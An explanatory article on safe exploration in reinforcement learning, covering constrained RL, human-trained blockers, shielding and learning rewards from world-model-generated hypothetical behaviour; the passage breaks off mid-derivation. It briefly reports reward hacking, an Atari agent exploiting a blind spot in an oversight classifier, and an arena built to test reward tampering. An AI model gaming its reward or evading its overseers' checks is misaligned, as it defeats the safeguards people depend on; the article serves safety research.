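# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: learning from hypothetical behaviour before acting

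## Why trial and error is unsafe, and what can be learned before acting

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by acting, observing the consequences and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict, because otherwise it would never find out whether they are better than the ones it already knows. A bad guess in a video game loses some points, but with a helicopter or a car it can wreck the machine or injure someone. The safe exploration problem is how an agent can learn what it needs to know without doing unacceptable harm while learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines the problem by the harm that arises from the learning process itself, so a training run can be unacceptable even if the resulting car drives perfectly.

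An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to drive a car off a cliff to learn not to. In the paper's simulated arena with an open edge, a standard agent fell off more than 900 times, in the best case, before it learned to stay on.

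### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is the situation of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. An *action* is what the agent does next, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states with the agent's actions in them. Researchers bundle these into a Markov decision process (MDP), which they write as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma)$: the set of states, the set of actions, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

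$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes late rewards count for less.

This definition does not forbid anything. It distinguishes an *unsafe state*, a situation the agent must not enter, only by its low reward, which the agent discovers by entering the state. Each real entry into an unsafe state is one *safety violation*, whether it happens while the agent is acting or while a person is collecting data for it.

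*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that the usual exploration rules do nothing to avoid dangerous situations. One common rule picks an action at random some of the time, and another treats every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. Engineers often hard-code an escape, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when the designers can list everything that could go wrong. Such a list is plausible for a helicopter over an empty field, but much less so for an agent that runs a power grid.

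Attaching a very large penalty to a bad outcome does not always prevent it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on Atari video games, and in two of them the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by misbehaving. The agents made fewer catastrophic moves but never stopped making them. In the table-tennis game Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once it avoided the danger, it no longer saw examples of it, its network drifted, and it had to repeat the mistake to learn to avoid it again. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action still swung between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3.

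### The hardest version of the problem

In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) describe what they call the hardest version of safe exploration. The agent starts without knowing how its environment works or where the unsafe states are, and it can learn about them only from a person. The reward function is also unknown. The person cannot write it as a formula but can judge examples of behaviour, and each judgement takes time. Leike and Reddy's examples of unsafe states include an embarrassing email to one's boss, which most people would recognise but few could write a program to detect.

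Earlier methods of learning from human feedback do not help here because they rely on people judging what the agent has actually done, so the agent has to send the email before anyone can label it.

There is a theoretical reason to think that safe exploration requires some outside help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that the usual guarantees for trial-and-error learning assume that no mistake is fatal, either because actions have no irreversible effects or because someone resets the agent at the start of each episode. Without such an assumption, they call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, because it cannot tell whether an untried action leads to disaster or to a very good outcome. Methods for safe exploration therefore differ mainly in what outside help they use and in whether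 they aim for few safety violations or none.

### What other methods require

Constrained reinforcement learning asks for a program that measures harm. As *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets it out, the designer adds to the MDP one or more cost functions $C_i$, which assign a cost to each transition, and a limit $d_i$ for each. The agent then maximises expected return $J(\pi)$ over the policies $\pi$ that satisfy

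$$J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Here $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $C_i$ under the policy, with later costs discounted in the same way as later rewards. The limit is separate from the reward, so the agent cannot make up for a fall by earning more reward. But someone has to specify $C_i$, which nobody can do in the hardest version of the problem. The limit also applies to an average, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still gives this as the standard objective. Suppose each fall costs 1 and, ignoring discounting, the limit is 0.01 per episode. A policy that falls once in a hundred episodes then meets the limit, even though it will fall about a hundred times in 10,000 episodes. The definition also describes the policy that training should end with. Whether the policies used during training respect the limit depends on the algorithm.

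Recent methods in this tradition mostly reduce safety violations without eliminating them. *CAPSULE* (2026), which perturbs risky actions, had the fewest violations of the algorithms compared on a simulated hopping robot, but it still had some. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the point in training by which 90 per cent of all violations have happened, and finds that they become much rarer in the later stages. That is a good result in simulation, but the early violations are the main danger when training a physical robot.

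Rahtz and colleagues describe the difference as one between soft and hard constraints, and Plaut and colleagues show how much the two can differ. Conventional learning theory requires only that the *average* loss per step go to zero. An agent whose mistakes grow as the square root of the number of steps meets that standard, even though it makes a thousand mistakes in a million steps and will make more. If a single mistake is irreparable, the *total* risk matters. Plaut and colleagues express the chance of surviving all $T$ steps as the product of the chances of surviving each step. An agent that is 99.99 per cent safe at every step has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

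Human intervention aims to prevent every catastrophe during training. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down, and block each catastrophic action before it took effect. They then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the rest of training. Agents trained without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of three games. Oversight reduced this to zero in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the ways to die are more varied, it cut the death rate about fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the classifier missed the danger, and it learned to die there because dying let it replay an easy level for more points.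 This is *reward hacking*, getting high reward through behaviour the user does not want.

The price is human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

the seconds a person needs per observation, times the number of observations for each catastrophic one, times the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, a little over four hours. The figure is low because a beginner attempts catastrophes constantly. With an agent that already avoided most of them, $\rho$ would be near 100,000 and the same simple lesson would take 110 days of watching.

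Robotics researchers still rely on human takeovers. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), current systems generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. The paper proposes giving these jobs to a second learned agent and keeping the human as a backstop, but the human must still stay alert. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* describes an accident during self-driving car development. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", in which staff had come to neglect formal safeguards.

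Shielding replaces the human guard with a formal checker. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the checker in advance. At each step, it either gives the agent a list of safe actions or corrects the agent's choice if it is unsafe. The paper also uses the example of a car and a cliff. The car must brake long before the edge, so the checker has to rule out every state from which the fall has become inevitable. Finding those states requires a written safety specification and at least a coarse, conservative model of how the car moves. The method is strong when both exist. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the formal model automatically from a small grid world and masks unsafe actions throughout training, so the agent never executes one. However, the grid world is itself a program, while a kitchen or a motorway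 has no source code from which to generate a model.

Other methods start from a policy already known to be safe. Plaut and colleagues discuss two algorithms that satisfy constraints the agent does not know at first, and note that both assume such a policy, as well as periodic resets and safety costs the agent can observe. They instead give the agent a mentor it can ask what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, and what was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, both the total added risk and the rate of asking can shrink to zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends this to agents that also pursue reward, which mostly follow an ordinary learning algorithm and ask in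 unfamiliar situations. The mentor must still be available while the agent is acting.

### Judging behaviour that never took place

Saunders and colleagues end by suggesting that an agent that has built a good model of its world in safe regions might work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them, much as chemists avoid certain substances to which no human has ever been exposed. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) turned a version of this idea into a method called ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". Rahtz and colleagues later extended it from simple 2D environments to 3D ones and from simulated users to real people.

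The procedure begins with data from the real environment. These are either *random trajectories*, from an agent that acts at random, or *safe demonstrations*, in which a competent person moves around and avoids unsafe states without necessarily doing the task. The developers use these data to train a *dynamics model* (often called a "world model" in recent work), a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. An optimiser then uses the model to generate *hypothetical behaviours*, trajectories that never took place, and looks for those on which a human judgement would be most useful. A person judges them, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns from the judgements to predict how good or unsafe a situation is. This cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions. The agent can then plan by looking several steps ahead with the dynamics model,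 carrying out the first part of the plan with the highest predicted reward, and planning again. The developers test the models and the agent as far as they can before releasing the agent into the real environment.

The person thus sees the car go over the cliff in a generated video. But the data in the first step are real, and an agent that acts at random may well enter unsafe states while collecting them. Reddy and colleagues accept this risk and argue that it is spread over many tasks, since one dynamics model can serve them all. The human demonstrators in the 3D study also made some mistakes. The method also relies heavily on the dynamics model's predictions, which are least reliable *out of distribution*, in situations unlike those in its training data. Many unsafe states will be out of distribution if the data collectors successfully avoided them.

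### Two running examples

The first is a navigation task that Reddy and colleagues designed to check the method. The agent is a point in a square with corners at (0,0) and (1,1). Its state is its position and its action is a velocity, each given by two numbers. It must reach a circular goal region in the lower left and stay out of a circular trap in the upper right. The user is a program that labels each step good if it ends inside the goal, unsafe if it ends inside the trap, and neutral otherwise, for rewards of 1, −10 and 0.

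In training the agent starts at (0,0), near the goal, but in the test it starts at (1,1), with the trap between it and the goal. Each step covers less than 0.01, so even a straight run along the diagonal takes more than 140 steps, and independent random steps would typically carry the agent only about 0.3 from its start in a 1,000-step episode. An agent that learns from its own experience in training rarely reaches the trap, so it has no reason to avoid it when the test begins. A hypothetical behaviour in this task is a single jump from the start to any chosen point in the square, including points inside the trap, though no real agent could make such a jump. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics in by hand (the next position is the current one plus the velocity, with some noise), so the example tests how questions are chosen and rewards are learned, but not whether a network can learn to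 predict the world.

The second example, from Rahtz and colleagues, is an experiment on that question. The agent moves through a 3D arena, which it sees in first-person colour images of 96 × 72 pixels. It can move forwards and backwards and turn left and right. Its task is to eat three apples, which it does by moving close to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps, about 15 seconds. The agent's starting place, the positions of the two open apples and the colours of the walls and floor vary between episodes. Paid contractors supply both the demonstrations and the judgements.

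The arena comes in two versions. The *cliff edge* version has no outer walls, and falling off is a safety violation that ends the episode immediately. The *dangerous blocks* version has outer walls and two red blocks near the gate, and touching either block is a violation. The blocks represent an exposed part of the agent's own machinery, through which an ordinary agent receives its reward. The reward is 0 when the blocks are about one metre apart and rises by 1 for each further metre. Bumping into one block falsifies the reward for a single step, while moving the other falsifies it for the rest of the episode. An agent that pushes the blocks far apart therefore gets a high score without eating anything.

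Both versions come in three sizes. The apples are the same distance from the agent's starting point in all three. Larger arenas are easier because the edge or the blocks are further away, which leaves more room for error.

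## Collecting the data: random trajectories or safe demonstrations

The dynamics model learns from recordings that need no rewards or labels, so the developers can collect them before anyone has chosen the agent's task. Data collection is also the only step before deployment that involves acting in the real environment, so any safety violation during training happens here.

The data need to cover as much as possible of the relevant range of states and actions. This *coverage* matters much more than skill at the task. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with imitation learning, in which an agent copies a demonstrator and the quality of the demonstrations limits its performance. A dynamics model can learn as much from a clumsy action as from a skilful one, and an agent that plans with the model may outperform anyone who supplied data. However, the method needs more data than imitation learning,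 because the model needs examples from the whole region in which the agent might plan, not only from the states an expert passes through.

### Random actions

Reddy and colleagues used random trajectories, mainly to keep their experiments simple. Random trajectories don't require an expert, and a program can collect them around the clock. A random policy also picks actions without regard to the state, so the recordings show different actions in similar situations, along with their results.

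Random trajectories tend to stay close to where they start. The distance that independent random steps typically cover grows with the square root of their number, so getting twice as far takes four times as long. ReQueST did not face this problem in the navigation task because its dynamics were hand-written, but one of the comparison methods did. It queried the simulated user only about states that a random policy had actually reached, and its reward model did not learn to recognise any unsafe states.

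They did learn a dynamics model from recorded data for a racing game, where the unsafe event, driving off the road, does no real damage. They warn that such models can be hard to learn from data collected in advance when the environment is visually complex. One remedy they suggest is to keep adding data from the agent as it trains, but this would put a half-trained agent back into the real environment.

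Designers can make a random agent travel further by having it repeat each action for several steps. Rahtz and colleagues built such an agent for comparison. It alternated between turning in one direction for up to five steps and walking forward for up to 20. They tuned both limits so that it would eat as many apples as possible, and it ate one of the three on average. In the cliff edge arena it also fell off in about half of its episodes, because an agent that travels far enough to reach the apples can also reach the edge.

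### Spreading the violations over many tasks

Reddy and colleagues' argument that many tasks can share the cost of random data relies on the fact that a new task in the same environment changes the rewards but leaves the physics alone. If collecting the data causes $V$ violations and the model then serves $n$ tasks, the cost is

$$\frac{V}{n} \text{ violations per task.}$$

Suppose that random exploration causes 200 violations and the model is used for 20 tasks, which averages ten violations per task. If a conventional agent would cause 50 violations learning each task from scratch, the shared dataset leads to fewer total violations from the fifth task onwards.

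The estimate is less favourable for the 3D arena, where Rahtz and colleagues needed 15,000 trajectories. Their random agent fell in half its episodes, so using it to collect them all would have caused about 7,500 falls. The standard agent fell about 900 times while learning one task, so the random dataset would have reduced total falls only after being used for about nine tasks.

This reasoning averages violations over tasks, which is reasonable if a violation means a scratched bumper. It fails if a single violation could kill someone, because no number of later tasks would make up for that. The violations also all happen at the start, before the model is useful, so a developer who expects 20 tasks but gets two ends up with 100 violations per task.

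The later tasks must also share the same dynamics. A robot arm that starts to carry heavier loads needs new data, and so does an agent whose next task lies in a region the random trajectories never reached. Human labour is easier to spread across tasks. If 160 hours of demonstrations serve 20 tasks, that is eight hours per task.

### How people supplied the data for the 3D arena

Rahtz and colleagues chose safe demonstrations. Twenty paid contractors worked eight hours each, a total of 160 person-hours, and produced 15,000 trajectories with about 10 million frames. At the arena's frame rate, that is roughly 46 hours of movement, so less than a third of the paid time became training data.

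The contractors were instructed mainly to explore, and not to try to eat apples in every demonstration. They were to visit the gate, the middle and the edges, and to look at the walls, apples and floor from many angles and distances. They were also to vary what they did, sometimes walking straight forwards or backwards for several seconds, sometimes spending most of the demonstration turning, and sometimes pressing the switch and sometimes avoiding it. Throughout, they had to be as careful as possible not to fall off or touch the red blocks.

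A keyboard key is either pressed or not, but the agent can move at any speed within a range, and the optimiser that later searches for hypothetical behaviours uses that whole range. Rahtz and colleagues therefore varied the size of each movement at random while the contractors held the keys down. This made the controls feel jerky, but the recordings covered both slow and fast movements. The resulting data mixed the two sources, since the contractors chose the direction of each movement but its size was random.

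Mistakes by the contractors caused all the violations during training in the ReQueST experiments. In the cliff edge arena, there were between 3 and 20 times fewer violations than with the standard agent, but by that ratio the contractors must still have fallen at least dozens of times. Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent this, and they suggest offering incentives for care. Not trying harder was reasonable in a simulated arena, but it means the experiment does not show how few violations there would be if the contractors were really trying to avoid them.

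Demonstrations also depend on finding enough people who can act safely. Walking around an arena is easy, though extremely monotonous, so 20 people can share the work, but few people can fly a helicopter. Rahtz and colleagues add that ordinary exploratory flying would not be enough for helicopter aerobatics, because the aircraft behaves differently during the manoeuvres and the data would have to include them. Demonstrators therefore need skill when only a skilled person can reach the relevant states.

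The easiest way to collect demonstrations is to record people who are already doing the job. As Rahtz and colleagues point out, this causes no additional violations. But the recordings mostly show the job going well, so a model trained on them can learn the wrong lesson.

### Removing every trajectory that contained a violation

Because of the contractors' mistakes, the training data for the main dynamics models included some real falls and collisions. To test whether the method depends on such violations, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained one and trained new dynamics models on the rest. They then used these models to generate new hypothetical behaviours and had contractors judge them. They trained new reward models on only these judgements, because the old ones would have reintroduced information about the violations.

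The agent's safety in the test did not change significantly in either the cliff edge or the dangerous blocks arena. This is the best evidence that the method can learn to avoid a hazard that nobody triggered during data collection.

The way the contractors judged behaviour helps to explain the result. They were told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block, so the dynamics model had to show the approach convincingly but did not have to show the fall. A hazard with no such warning zone is a harder case. The recordings also still contained plenty of near misses after the falls were removed, since the contractors had been told to visit the edges. The test therefore does not show what would happen with demonstrators so cautious that they never went near the edge.

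Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video-predicting model on 200 simulated control tasks and examined where its predictions were plausible but wrong. These errors were concentrated where data was scarce, especially around the edge of the states the recordings covered. If the recordings are safe demonstrations, hazards probably begin around that edge, so the model may mispredict them.

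### Models that predict success whatever the robot does

Robotics offers a larger test of what careful data leave out, because most recordings of robot arms show a person guiding the arm through a task successfully. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, studied a fault that they call *optimism bias*, in which a dynamics model predicts success for actions that would really fail. They took action sequences that work and altered them so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or opening the gripper too early, while leaving the starting image unchanged. Let $Y(\hat{v}) = 1$ if the predicted video $\hat{v}$ shows success and 0 if it does not. The bias is then

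$$\text{OB} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\hat{v}) \mid \text{the actions fail in reality}\,\right],$$

the share of failing action sequences for which the model shows a success. A model with a score of 0 predicts every failure, and one with a score of 1 predicts none.

Yang and colleagues found that the bias was widespread across 12 model configurations, including both robot models and general video generators. Larger models were not reliably better at following the commanded action, and realistic-looking video was a poor indicator of whether a model had followed it. They suspect that the cause is training data dominated by successes, but their benchmark cannot show whether they are right because they compared existing models instead of training one model on different data.

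Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a simple argument for how this could happen. Write $x$ for the situation and $a$ for the action, and let $f(x,a)$ be a model that predicts whether the action will succeed. Suppose that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, so that every recorded action is $a = \pi(x)$. Now define a second model that ignores the action altogether:

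$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

On every recorded example, $h$ makes the same prediction as $f$, so the two have the same training error. A model can therefore learn "a hand near a cup is followed by a lifted cup", regardless of what the hand does, without increasing its training error. Xu and colleagues note that a trained network will not necessarily ignore actions, since it may learn the effect of an action from related situations.

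Their measurements suggest that real models' predictions barely depend on the action. They further trained a released model on the official data for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, then tested it on 484 action sequences that had failed when executed. The model assigned about 80 per cent of them a value above 0.5, the authors' threshold for a predicted success. The average value for the failing actions was 0.602, almost the same as the 0.605 for the matching successful ones.

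Xu and colleagues repeated the test on a physical arm that had to pick up and place a cup. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, a video model's predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure. The program that made this comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because for a similar model trained only on successes, it counted 13 of 15 predictions as successes, while a majority of three human raters saw success in 8. Even 8 out of 15 is a poor record for a model meant to warn of failure.

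This matters for any method that asks people to judge hypothetical behaviour. Suppose the model generates a video in which a robot lifts a full cup with a loose grip and nothing spills. The person rightly gives it a high score, because the video shows a good outcome. The reward model learns correctly from that score, and the agent then chooses the loose grip and drops the cup. More careful judging would not help, because the mistake is in the video.

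One likely reason the 3D arena did not show the same problem after the falls were removed is that the contractors did not behave like expert demonstrators. They had been told to do different things in the same places, and the size of each movement was random, so a model that ignored the action would have made large errors in training. If this is right, coverage of actions matters as much as coverage of places, and a thousand recordings of a perfect lift add very little coverage of actions.

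### Adding failures

Xu and colleagues also tried to fix the models. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions by varying amounts from some point onwards, and executed every altered sequence. They then trained the models further on the failures and on the altered sequences that still succeeded. The share of failing LIBERO sequences for which the models predicted success fell from about 80 per cent to between 30 and 43 per cent, depending on the training run. On the physical arm, it fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

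The improvement came with more false alarms. In the main LIBERO comparison, the share of successful sequences that the model marked as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent. A model that has learned nothing can also miss few failures by rejecting almost every sequence. On one group of longer tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of failures, but it also rejected 99 per cent of successes. Developers therefore have to check both kinds of error.

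The kind of failure also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared 140 failures made by altering demonstrations with 140 new failures by a robot policy, using the same amount of training. The average gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations but only 0.014 with the policy's own failures, because the model trained on the latter mostly gave everything lower values. An altered demonstration begins exactly like a successful one, so comparing the two shows what difference the action made. This fits the argument about $h(x)$, but the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that a policy's own failures are useless in general.

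*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) uses a similar idea. It trains on attempts that fail only because the gripper is slightly out of place, on the grounds that such failures are hard to distinguish from successes and common in robot policies. About 50 successes and 50 failures per task were enough to adapt a model that had already learned from 35,000 simulated recordings.

Collecting failures is a problem for safe exploration because somebody has to carry out the failing actions. Xu and colleagues used 90 failed attempts on the physical arm, which is acceptable when the worst outcome is a dropped cup, but if the failure were a fall off a cliff, each recorded failure would be a safety violation.

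Several groups therefore produce the failures in simulation. *WorldGuide* (2026) produces crude mistakes through disturbances, such as noisy control and moved objects, and subtler ones by running half-trained versions of the robot's policy. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on simulated failures reduced the error in predicted object movements by 28.2 per cent, and by 35.0 per cent for objects the model had not seen. The model also became better at reconstructing videos of real failures, although all the additional training took place in simulation. It needed both failed and successful contacts, because it learned from the failures how objects respond when the gripper pushes or misses them, and from successful holding that a grasped object stays grasped.

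*SafeDojo* (2026) comes closest to what safe exploration calls for, which is to keep deliberate collisions in simulation and collect only safe demonstrations on the real robot. For each group of simulated tasks, it uses 750 trajectories with collisions and 750 without. To adapt to a real arm, it uses 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe recordings from the robot. This approach requires a simulator with collisions realistic enough to learn from, which isn't available in the hardest version of the problem.

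### Letting the robot play

Play is a compromise between random actions and demonstrations. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), one model proposed tasks based on the scene, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a second model tried to carry them out with a real arm. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how the arm behaved, and it often missed, slipped or knocked things over. Limits on the joints and the workspace kept it from making drastic movements, and it could run for up to eight hours without supervision.

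They trained one video model on six hours of this play and another on six hours of human demonstrations. The two models predicted successful actions about equally well, with an image error of 0.082 for the play model and 0.084 for the demonstration model (lower is better). The play model was more accurate on missed grasps (0.066 against 0.080) and collisions (0.074 against 0.086). The most common error of the models trained on human data was, again, predicting success when the action failed.

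Variety alone is not enough, because the data has to cover the actions that the agent will later consider. Yin and colleagues also asked people to play freely with the objects, and the resulting model was the worst of all at predicting how well different robot policies would perform. They suggest that people handled the objects in ways that no robot policy would, so the additional data covered the wrong actions.

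Developers can also choose which data to collect based on the model's weaknesses. Hansen and Wang score possible trajectories by how unreliable the model's predictions for them seem, and carry out the highest-scoring one. As few as 50 new trajectories chosen this way adapted their model to an unfamiliar environment. This fills gaps efficiently in simulation, but it would deliberately send a real robot where its model is least reliable. If the model was trained on careful demonstrations, that may well be towards the hazard. Joint and workspace limits like those in PlayWorld would help only with dangers the designers had already thought of.

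### Checking the data before training

Rahtz and colleagues found that their contractors' work was of mixed quality. Some contractors spent whole trajectories standing almost still or walking in a straight line. The researchers first checked the recordings by playing many videos in a grid at high speed, which makes idle or repetitive ones easy to spot.

They then plotted histograms of how many steps in each trajectory had no action, how often the action changed, and how many different actions occurred. A contractor who holds down one key produces a trajectory with hardly any action changes, and the histograms show whether such trajectories are common in the dataset.

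The last check was to count key events. If hardly any trajectories show an apple disappearing, the model has little chance of learning what happens when the agent eats one. Rahtz and colleagues could identify these events from the rewards the simulated arena recorded. A real kitchen has no such record, so they suggest training classifiers on part of the data to recognise important situations, then counting how often each one occurs in the rest. The findings on robot arms suggest also counting near misses and failed attempts, and checking whether the recordings show more than one action in each important situation.

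A dataset's total size can hide gaps in its coverage. In Hansen and Wang's collection, the 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26 per cent of all frames and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7 per cent, even though every task had the same number of episodes. They compensated by drawing training examples equally from each task, which gives rare material more weight but doesn't add situations that were never recorded.

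## Training the model that predicts what would happen

The next step is to train the dynamics model, which has to predict the results of action sequences that nobody carried out.

### The probability of a trajectory

Reddy and colleagues treat the model as a probability distribution over whole trajectories. It gives a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T)$ the probability

$$p_\phi(\tau) \propto p_\phi(s_0) \times p_\phi(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \times p_\phi(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \times \cdots \times p_\phi(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}),$$

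where $\phi$ stands for the network's learned weights. The factor $p_\phi(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$. In the 3D arena, it would be high for an agent that stands on the floor facing the centre, as it does at the start of every episode, and almost zero for one that hangs in mid-air. Each of the other factors is the probability that state $s_{t+1}$ follows when the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Together, these make up the dynamics model.

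The formula treats all actions as equally likely, so running towards the edge scores as well as walking carefully if the consequences are realistic. Safe exploration needs this because people have to see the results of actions a sensible agent would avoid. Since the factors multiply, one unrealistic step can bring the probability of a whole video near zero, as when a car drives normally for 49 steps and then jumps across the track. The optimiser that later generates hypothetical behaviours can use this score to keep them realistic.

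Training searches for the weights that make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum,

$$\log p_\phi(\tau) = \log p_\phi(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \text{constant},$$

so every recorded transition becomes a training example. The network receives a state and an action, and training raises the probability it gives to the state that really came next.

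### The model for the racing game

In the racing game, a state is an image of 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. Reddy and colleagues used a design that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 2018, which first compresses each image. An *encoder* network reduces the image to a code of 32 numbers, and a *decoder* network redraws the image from the code. Training adjusts both networks together so that the redrawn image matches the original. The two networks form a *variational autoencoder*, whose training also makes similar codes produce similar images.

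A single image does not show how fast the car is moving. The design therefore includes a *recurrent network*, which keeps a memory of 256 numbers and updates it at each step from the latest code and action. From this memory $h_t$, the model predicts the next code $z_{t+1}$ as a mixture of five bell curves:

$$p(z_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} m_k \, \mathcal{N}(z_{t+1};\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2).$$

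The weights $m_k$ add up to 1, and each bell curve can stand for a different outcome. Suppose the next stretch of road, still out of view, is equally likely to bend left or right. A model that predicted only the average would show a road that bends neither way. A mixture can give half the probability to each bend, and sampling from it produces one or the other.

Compressing 12,288 numbers to 32 loses information. Omitting a hazard that covers only a few pixels adds little to the redrawing error, so training may produce an encoder that drops it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Towards Safe World Models*, that compact codes can lose information about hazards and are difficult to inspect. They add that a code may be good enough for predicting reward and still lack the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

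### The model for the 3D arena

Rahtz and colleagues needed a larger model, with about 50 million parameters. Its encoder condenses all the images from the episode so far into a summary of 1,024 numbers. A recurrent predictor then updates the summary for each further action without any new images, and a decoder turns any summary back into a picture that people can judge. The decoder has 28 million parameters, more than half the total, while the predictor, which has to capture how the arena changes, has about 4 million.

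This model doesn't use a mixture. It predicts one image for each step, and training minimises the squared difference between its pixels and those of the real image. For a starting step $t$, let $h_t$ be the encoder's summary, $M$ the predictor and $D$ the decoder. The predictor repeatedly computes $h_{t+k} = M(h_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1})$, and the loss is

$$\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}_t} \left\lVert D(h_{t+k}) - o_{t+k} \right\rVert^2,$$

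where $o_{t+k}$ is the real image $k$ steps later. For each recorded trajectory, Rahtz and colleagues chose six starting steps $\mathcal{T}$ at random and ran the predictor for 150 steps from each. To save memory, they decoded only ten of those 150 steps, the set $\mathcal{K}_t$, and compared these with the recording.

At the arena's frame rate, 150 steps last 2.5 seconds. That is longer than the 50-frame clips people later judged and the 100-step plans the agent considered, but only a sixth of a full episode.

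The model needs to predict many steps in training because it has to do so in use. A model trained only on single steps always starts from a real recorded state during training. To generate a long video, it has to continue from its own previous prediction, which is slightly wrong in ways that never occurred in training. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch *exposure bias* in *Persistent Robot World Models*. They argue that more single-step training cannot fix it, however large the dataset, because that training never includes the flawed inputs. The multi-step loss rises when an error at step 3 ruins the picture at step 120, so training adjusts the model to prevent such errors.

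Training took about two weeks on eight graphics processors for each of the six versions of the arena. The final error was about 15 on the training recordings and about 30 on recordings the model had not seen. A gap this large suggests the model had partly memorised the training recordings.

### How errors accumulate

Even a very accurate model becomes unreliable over long predictions. Suppose that each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a prediction of $T$ steps goes wrong somewhere is

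$$1 - 0.999^T,$$

which is about 9.5 per cent for 100 steps and 59 per cent for a 900-step episode. For 99 per cent of full episodes to contain no error, the error rate would have to be about one step in 90,000.

Real errors are not independent, because each prediction starts from the last one. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after $t$ steps. If each step multiplies the existing error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\delta$ of new error, then

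$$e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_T \le \delta \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} L^k.$$

With $L = 1$, the error after 100 steps is at most $100\delta$. With $L = 1.05$ the limit is about $2{,}600\delta$, and with $L = 0.95$ it stays below $20\delta$. The value of $L$ depends on the situation. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so early errors fade. Small errors can grow when an agent is at the edge of a cliff, because a few centimetres decide whether it falls.

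A standard result, the *simulation lemma*, limits how far such errors can distort the expected return of a policy $\pi$. It assumes that every reward lies between 0 and $R$, and that the model and the real environment have the same starting states and rewards. It also assumes that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability. One can then pair simulated and real trajectories so that they are still identical after $t$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Once they separate, their rewards differ by at most $R$ per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

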